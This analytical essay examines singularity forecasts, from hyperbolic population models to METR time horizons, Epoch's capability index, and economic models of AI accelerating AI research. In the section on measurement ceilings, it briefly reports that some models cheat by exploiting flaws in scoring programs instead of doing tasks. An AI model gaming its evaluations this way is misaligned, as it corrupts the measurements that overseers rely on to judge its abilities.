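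This result shows a weakness in judging a forecast by whether its curve is still on target. The total population is the sum of all past growth, so it responds slowly when the cause of growth changes. Checking the growth rate, or better still the births behind it, would have revealed the problem years sooner.

### What broke

Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The United Nations (2024) puts fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly.

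The subsistence assumption in Kremer's model failed. Technology and output continued to rise, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and families got smaller. More people could still mean more technology, but the feedback from technology to population had ended.

Cohen says in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which discusses birth control on its last page. Von Foerster's group wrote that stopping population growth would mean cutting the birth rate by about half and the average family to just over two children, which is close to what happened. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on large families. They didn't foresee that birth rates would fall so far without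 anyone setting a worldwide target. They left the birth rate out of the formula because nothing in two thousand years of data showed it changing in this way.

### Complexity researchers who found singularities

Several researchers on complex systems have nonetheless derived their own dates for a singularity, using the kind of reasoning about interacting parts that critics use against extrapolation.

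Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that technology and cooperation reinforce each other. Better technology brings more people into contact, which causes conflict at first and then leads to institutions that reduce it. People also cooperate without planning to, when others can build on the traces they leave in a shared environment. Heylighen's examples include Wikipedia, where one person's unfinished article prompts someone else to improve it. A better shared medium spreads innovations faster, and some of those innovations improve the medium.

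For the mathematics, Heylighen uses two equations by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which N is population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants:

N′ = a · (b · T − N) · N

T′ = c · N · T

The first equation is the earlier logistic equation with a ceiling, b · T, that rises as technology improves. In the second, technology grows faster when there are more people. An S-curve with a rising ceiling can therefore become a hyperbola. The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962, but von Foerster's formula fit equally well and still failed.

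Heylighen accepts that the model breaks down after 1962, because families became smaller. He suggests that the feedback moved from the number of people to their health, education and skills, so innovation can keep accelerating while the population levels off. This is plausible, and roughly matches how parents invest more in fewer children. But he concedes that "human potential" is hard to quantify. Population was a poor choice for the forecast, but it could be counted, while human potential can't yet be measured well enough to tell whether it is following a hyperbola.

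Heylighen's evidence for a date is also weaker than it looks. He lists estimates by Vinge, von Foerster, Kurzweil, and Johansen and Sornette, and concludes that they cluster around 2040, give or take a decade or two. One of the four is the population forecast whose model, by his own account, stopped working after 1962, and another relies partly on population data. Heylighen himself puts little weight on the date. He expects a transition at that point to a higher level of organization, as when single cells joined to form multicellular organisms. Humanity and its technology would form a "global brain" with an intelligence that people today cannot imagine.

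Johansen and Sornette, who study sudden breaks such as market crashes and the failure of materials, fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, world economic output and several stock market indices. The curves reach infinity at a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. Demographers usually divide a population by age and region before projecting it, but Johansen and Sornette deliberately use totals. They argue that when a material is about to break, the total noise from all its tiny cracks predicts the failure better than a detailed study of any one crack, and that the same may be true of societies.

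Their date comes from a hyperbola with added waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches. This is the log-periodic formula that Jin and colleagues also tried on their count of AI systems. The margin of ten years comes from adding or removing a few data points and refitting, so it doesn't cover the choice of formula. Without the waves, the same population data give 2078, and a second solution with the waves gives 2079, both well outside the range of 2042 to 2062.

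The stock market result is weaker support than it seems. The best fit to the Dow Jones index puts the singularity in 2053, very close to the date from population. But Johansen and Sornette discarded all but five of their many fits because some constants fell outside the ranges they considered reasonable. The simpler hyperbola gives 2068 for the same index.

With forty more years of data, the estimated date also moved 25 years later. Von Foerster's estimate, with its error, covered roughly 2021 to 2032, and the new range doesn't overlap it. One would expect this if growth had stopped accelerating, because a hyperbola fitted to slower growth reaches infinity later.

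### Cities that have to keep innovating

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues reached a singularity by comparing cities. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), they found that measures of wealth and innovation, such as wages and patents, rise roughly with population to the power of 1.2. A city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much, or 15% more per person. They put this into a growth equation:

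N′ = p · N^β − q · N

N is the city's population, the first term is the growth its output can support, and the second is the growth lost to maintaining its current residents. If β were below 1, maintenance would eventually take up all the output and the population would level off on an S-curve. With β above 1, a city that is growing at all grows faster and faster, and the formula gives an infinite population in a finite time.

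No city can grow to infinite size, so Bettencourt and West's group treat the singular date as a deadline for innovation. If conditions stay the same, the city runs out of resources before that date, then stagnates or collapses. A major innovation, on the scale of the steam engine or the computer, can change the constants in the growth equation and start a new cycle with a later singular date. But the city is larger by then, and larger cities tend to reach the next crisis sooner, so the time between innovations has to keep shrinking.

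Of these models, this one is closest to what critics of extrapolation have in mind, because it includes changes of regime from the start. But like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, it has no mechanism to ensure that the next innovation arrives on time. And if each cycle is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, the cycles converge on a finite date, like the doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion, so the resets only postpone the singularity. The data also compare large cities with small ones, which doesn't necessarily show how any one city changes as it grows.

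### Why infinity usually means a change of regime

None of these researchers expects an infinite quantity of anything. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as mathematical idealizations that signal a transition. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster as it settles. The idealized equations give infinitely many rotations in a finite time. They describe almost all of the motion correctly but fail badly at the very end, when air and friction dominate and the coin stops.

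They think the same is happening to humanity. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their singular date. Because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years in their data, they regard the slowdown as the rounding-off that any real system shows near a singularity, and think the transition has already begun.

The comparison with a coin understates the failure. More than half of the present population has been added since 1974, so those last few decades, though brief, contain most of the growth. A coin also speeds up until almost the end, whereas population growth has been slowing for half a century. If acceleration counts as evidence that a singularity is approaching, and deceleration as evidence that it has begun, it is hard to see what population figures could count against it.

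If a quantity x grows as x′ = a · x^(1+e) with a positive e, it reaches infinity at a finite date t*. No real quantity can be infinite, so something in the model must change before then. The date t* is therefore the latest point at which the model can fail, and it can fail much earlier. Population growth departed from its fitted curve more than fifty years before the curve's singular date. Similarly, if a hyperbola fitted to data on technology reaches infinity in 2045, this shows, at most, that the hyperbola will stop applying by 2045. It doesn't show whether AGI will arrive before then.

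Complexity science therefore supports extrapolation as well as criticism of it. It gives reasons to expect runaway growth, since interacting feedbacks can produce an explosion that none of them would cause alone, but also reasons to expect the rules to change before growth reaches infinity. General principles can't settle which to expect, and the same history is often consistent with both. Johansen and Sornette report that the economist Robin Hanson described world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. He also found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2050 fits the data reasonably well. With the three exponentials, each new regime brings faster growth at a steady rate, so output doesn't reach infinity at any date.

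The mathematics also does not describe what a new regime would be like. Johansen and Sornette's own scenarios for the time around 2052 include a severe recession on an exhausted planet, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets. They suggest that settling other planets could start a new acceleration towards another singularity, probably centuries later.

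## What AI progress curves measure

Von Foerster's formula projected population, which is measured by counting people. AI capability has no comparably clear unit, so a forecaster has to decide what to measure before extending a curve of AI progress. Two popular choices are METR's time horizon, which expresses capability in hours of human work, and Epoch AI's index, the ECI, which expresses it in points. Both have risen steeply, but the implications for AGI depend on what an hour or a point represents.

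### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

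Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then did timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, calculated as a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

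p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The curve also gives 95% success at about two minutes, but the researchers say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

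Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That was about the same as for older models, so anyone who needed reliable results would have seen little progress. Horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the AI may be much faster. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for five hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

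Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. They trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, this inflates every model's horizon but affects the slope much less.

### Three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In the new analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The table extrapolates from that figure at each of the three rates.

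| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Horizon after one year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 39 times | 18 hours | 209 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 330 times | 37 hours | 1,750 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 5,050 times | 92 hours | 27,000 hours |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. After three years, the slowest rate leads to tasks that would take such an employee about five weeks, and the fastest to tasks that would take more than thirteen years.

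Part of the difference reflects real acceleration, which Epoch AI's comparison of curves also found, but the choice of tasks matters too. For models released since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new one gives 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the 73 tasks it added, the 15 it removed and the 53 it revised. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Over three years, a doubling time of 165 days means hundredfold growth and one of 131 days means 330-fold growth, so a revision that METR regards as routine more than tripled the extrapolation.

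### Where the tasks run out

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" literally. METR excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its fitted trend.

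Some models make the ceiling problem worse by cheating, exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the fastest of the three rates.

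On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite of tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

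Astra, released a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, provides a useful check on the earlier trends. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the 207-day trend would have predicted about 14 hours, the 131-day trend 24 hours and the 89-day trend 48 hours. Astra's reported work week, or 40 hours, falls between the last two. The figure is rounded, second-hand and based on a different set of tasks, but people who extrapolated the recent trend did much better than those who expected a return to the old one.

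In the same update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment, and they did less well, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding or mathematics, because success may be ill-defined or take months to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the models' shortfall didn't surprise him.

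### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's graph implies that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is the same amount of progress as going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating how hard each task is for AI from the models' own successes and failures. They found that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI overall, but that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but going from there to five-hour tasks is much harder.

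Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, which may explain part of the fast growth METR measured in those years. It can't explain the growth after that, because difficulty rises steadily again for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

Epoch AI builds the ECI without timing anyone. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

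s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI takes the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and a that reproduce them best. The ECI is C on a convenient scale. Since no model has to take every test, a new benchmark can replace one that models have mastered without breaking the series. Nguyen and Fithian note the price of this flexibility, which is that an ECI point has no everyday meaning.

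Forecasters interpret ECI points by converting them into hours. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by Ramez Naam, describes the rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. A 15-point gain thus means three doublings, or a horizon eight times as long. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR found that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so estimates made this way have also risen quickly.

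Converting points to time horizons is itself an extrapolation once models pass METR's ceiling, and small errors in the conversion rate compound. A 30-point gain makes the horizon 64 times as long if each doubling takes five points, but only 32 times as long if it takes six.

The conversion also shows that whether growth looks exponential depends on the unit. If the ECI rises by the same number of points each year, its graph is a straight line, while the same models plotted in hours show exponential growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither graph can show how fast AI is improving, because no measure of AI capability has equal steps as the Celsius scale does, so a one-point gain could be a small advance or a huge one.

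This is right about the speed of progress in the abstract, but forecasters often ask something narrower, such as when AI will complete month-long software projects. They can check whether a system has done so without knowing how much "better" it is. Lewis's objection still applies to the forecast itself, because extending the line assumes that future steps will take about as much time and effort as past ones, and equal spacing on the graph is no evidence for that.

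METR has also tried measuring progress in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that they spent about $2,500 on each further 1% reduction. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Dollars are easier to interpret than ECI points, but the result applies to one unusually well-optimized problem.

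### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that favour AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of these differences: a computer can score every task, none involves working with others, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. The graph does show which models are better at a demanding kind of work and roughly when they became better, so his conclusion that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers goes too far. But his criticism does affect how a time horizon in hours should be interpreted outside the test.

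Two of METR's own results show how large the effect can be. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to solve the same problems, because the contractors first had to become familiar with the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who already knows the code less than one hour.

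Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work at two AI companies. OpenAI published the success rates of its research agents on assignments of different lengths in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates from these that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

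Naam argues that these gaps are much larger than the tenfold difference people had expected between METR's testers and experts. But tenfold is only the middle of METR's range. If researchers at OpenAI and Google judge a task's length by how long it would take someone who knows the code, as seems likely, the difference between insiders and outsiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Unclear instructions, the need to coordinate with colleagues, and changes that pass tests but that nobody would accept could plausibly account for the remaining factor of about two to eight. The benchmark and the company records may then both be accurate, and it would be a mistake to read a METR hour as an hour of an experienced employee's time.

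### Whether the gap is widening

A large gap matters less than it seems if it stays the same size. Suppose real work lags the benchmark by a factor of G, and both double every d months. Real work then reaches any given level later by

delay = d · log₂ G

Naam thinks the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of roughly 100. A gap of that size means a delay of 6.6 doublings, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or just under four years at the older rate of 207 days. Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 mean a delay of about a year and a half at the faster rate.

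Kwa and colleagues at METR made this argument from the start. They wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that complete many software tasks that take humans days or weeks. To check whether progress was slower on less tidy work, they also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the tidier ones. As Naam acknowledges, the *AI 2027* forecasters had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ considerably.

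The evidence on messiness is helpful but limited, because even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. AI could improve more slowly at work that lacks automatic scoring, and Naam thinks it does. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't confirm this.

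According to OpenAI figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, which means that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

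A curve of METR's kind through each month's two rates, placing each at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough idea of the growth at other levels:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the gap with METR's trend is widening quickly at 80% success, slowly at 50%, and not at all at 25%. Naam's claim holds for the success rate he chose, but someone who chose a lower one could use the same data to argue that real work is keeping pace.

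The bottom row is also the least certain, because it lies furthest from the measurements. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, and the doubling time would be less than eight months. The average success rate also depends on the mix of work. TechRadar reports rates from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder assignments of the same length, the average will understate how much the agents have improved.

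The choice of row greatly affects the forecast. Going from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's horizon does, agents get there in under three years. If it doubles every 19 months, they need almost fifteen. An employer who can easily check results may not have to wait that long, because an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful if its failures are easy to spot. An employer who can't judge the work without redoing it needs the higher success rate, and the evidence for steady doubling is weakest for that kind of work.

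## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The time-horizon trends show how fast AI has improved, but not whether the pace will change once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Researchers model this feedback loop to study that question. They specify how much research each improvement makes possible and how much the next one needs, then calculate whether progress speeds up or slows down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified this return on reinvested thinking as the key issue in Good's argument.

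### An equation for producing ideas

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

A′ / A = k · E^p · A^(−b)

In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power ("compute") to train an equally capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A′/A is the growth rate of efficiency, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent p sets how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

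If p is 0.6 and b is 0.4, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%, and doubling efficiency lowers it by 24%. With constant effort, progress would slow down as efficiency rose. To keep growth steady, a company would need 59% more effort for each doubling of efficiency.

With AI researchers, efficiency can supply that effort itself. If the same improvements also make AI cheaper to run, a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Once they do all the research, E grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

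A′ / A = k · A^(p−b)

This is the growth law from the population models, with p − b as the feedback strength e. In the table, p is 0.6, b is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| p − b | Second doubling | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | never |
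| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 20 years | 101 years | never |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but growth still reaches infinity in the top row. Research is also fully automated in the bottom row, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. In this equation, an intelligence explosion depends on p being larger than b, although Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one. Growth that slows can still matter a great deal, since ten doublings amount to a thousandfold gain.

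### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

The equation permits only three kinds of growth: slower than exponential, exponential, or reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes this restriction to the equation's use of powers. If growth instead follows A′ = A · log(A), it outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date, like Kurzweil's double exponential. That could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of others grew. But few formulas give this kind of growth, according to the essay, and a little duplication or difficulty in finding ideas would rule it out.

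A more practical limit is the time one generation of AI needs to produce the next. Growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. In the top row of the table, the nineteenth doubling would take just under a month. If every doubling needed a new AI model, and a company could never build and test one in less than a month, the formula would fail at that doubling. Efficiency would already have grown about 260,000-fold by then, so the formula could still be right to predict an enormous increase even if growth never became infinite.

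Doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers without making them more intelligent, so the essay calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable only if the first AI researchers can replace human ones, because running more copies would not supply an ability that research needs and they lack.

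### Multiplying the links in a loop

In practice, people and AI systems do research together, and better algorithms feed back into that research by several routes. Cunningham and colleagues draw these routes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and an elasticity for each arrow. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total feedback.

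Their basic graph has two loops. Existing algorithms directly affect how fast researchers find new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − b. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search. The condition for acceleration is

(1 − b) + (discovery from capability) × (capability from efficiency) > 1

In a hypothetical case, b is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding b gives a total of 0.9, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.2 rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Because a loop's strength is the product of its links, one weak link can make the whole loop weak, and a link of zero reduces the loop's strength to zero.

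Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. They distinguish both from automation, because a company could automate all its research and still find new ideas harder to come by or run short of compute, data or human judgment. These shortages don't change the formula, but they can weaken its links as AI improves.

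### Faster algorithms without a faster economy

The condition includes only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. They call the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy broad capabilities. AI could become much better at optimizing training code, and so speed up its own improvement, while making little progress at managing projects or advising patients. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if their gains from better algorithms did not shrink too fast. Spillovers could sustain those gains, for example if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far less data.

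Acceleration can also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute by a factor of a million, the other step still uses as much as before, so the total can fall by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A forecaster who measured the feedback loop between AI and AI research during a growth spurt would find it self-sustaining and wrongly conclude that it would stay so.

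### Estimating the strength of the loop

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is p/b. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so p/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. By one estimate, efficiency triples each year, and effort, counting both staff and compute, also roughly triples. This makes p/b about 1, so each doubling of effort roughly doubles efficiency.

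To link efficiency to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI. Across past models, each doubling of compute went with about 4.5 more ECI points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

The evidence on the remaining link, from capability to effort, is thin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would increase effort by only about 48%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared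 to be strengthening. One sign of this is OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

The result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One of the estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, p/b rises to 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop already sustains itself. Errors that would lower the return to research are just as easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because of all the new AI labour. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

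### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputes the hypothesis's assumptions about growth after that point. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research.

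These examples are good evidence that b is above zero, but an explosion is impossible only if b is at least as large as p. The semiconductor figures suggest that b was much smaller than p. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so p/b was about 5. If chip research effort had also doubled with every doubling of capacity, the equation would have given an explosion. That didn't happen because people did the research, and faster chips don't increase the number of people.

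Thorstad's example therefore shows that research can badly need the extra effort AI researchers are supposed to supply, but not that they will supply enough. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put p/b at only about 1, so the margin is far smaller than it was for chips. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

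Thorstad's stronger argument is about how long the growth must last. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if the model were right about the first doubling, a forecaster would still have to explain why the same relation should hold for the next nine. Thorstad points to world population, which once grew hyperbolically but no longer does. He argues that extraordinary growth claims need extraordinary evidence, and that defenders of the singularity hypothesis haven't provided it.

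This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts growth by many orders of magnitude. It has less force against the weaker claim that AI research may speed up for a few doublings. With p/b close to 1, a prediction that progress will slow also depends on uncertain estimates.

### Whether research runs out of compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, including nights and weekends, would do about fifty times as much work each week as a person. The value of that work depends on how well labour can replace compute.

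Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much is gained by adding more of the other. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases to fifty times its original level, compute stays the same and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 50 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
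|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 7.1 times | unlimited |
| 2 | 16 times | unlimited |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects whether an explosion can occur on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires p to exceed b. If σ is exactly 1, p multiplied by labour's share must exceed b. With p at 0.6, b at 0.4 and equal shares for labour and compute, the product is only 0.3, so the explosion in the first table no longer occurs. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

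Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, so experiments on models of nearly that size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu use the number of these experiments a company could afford, instead of raw compute, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

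The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. Their estimates of σ would still hold if the true share was constant but different, but might not if it changed. The assumption of a constant share affects the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. The first estimate is doubtful for another reason, which is that adding training compute to the calculation changed the result. That shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

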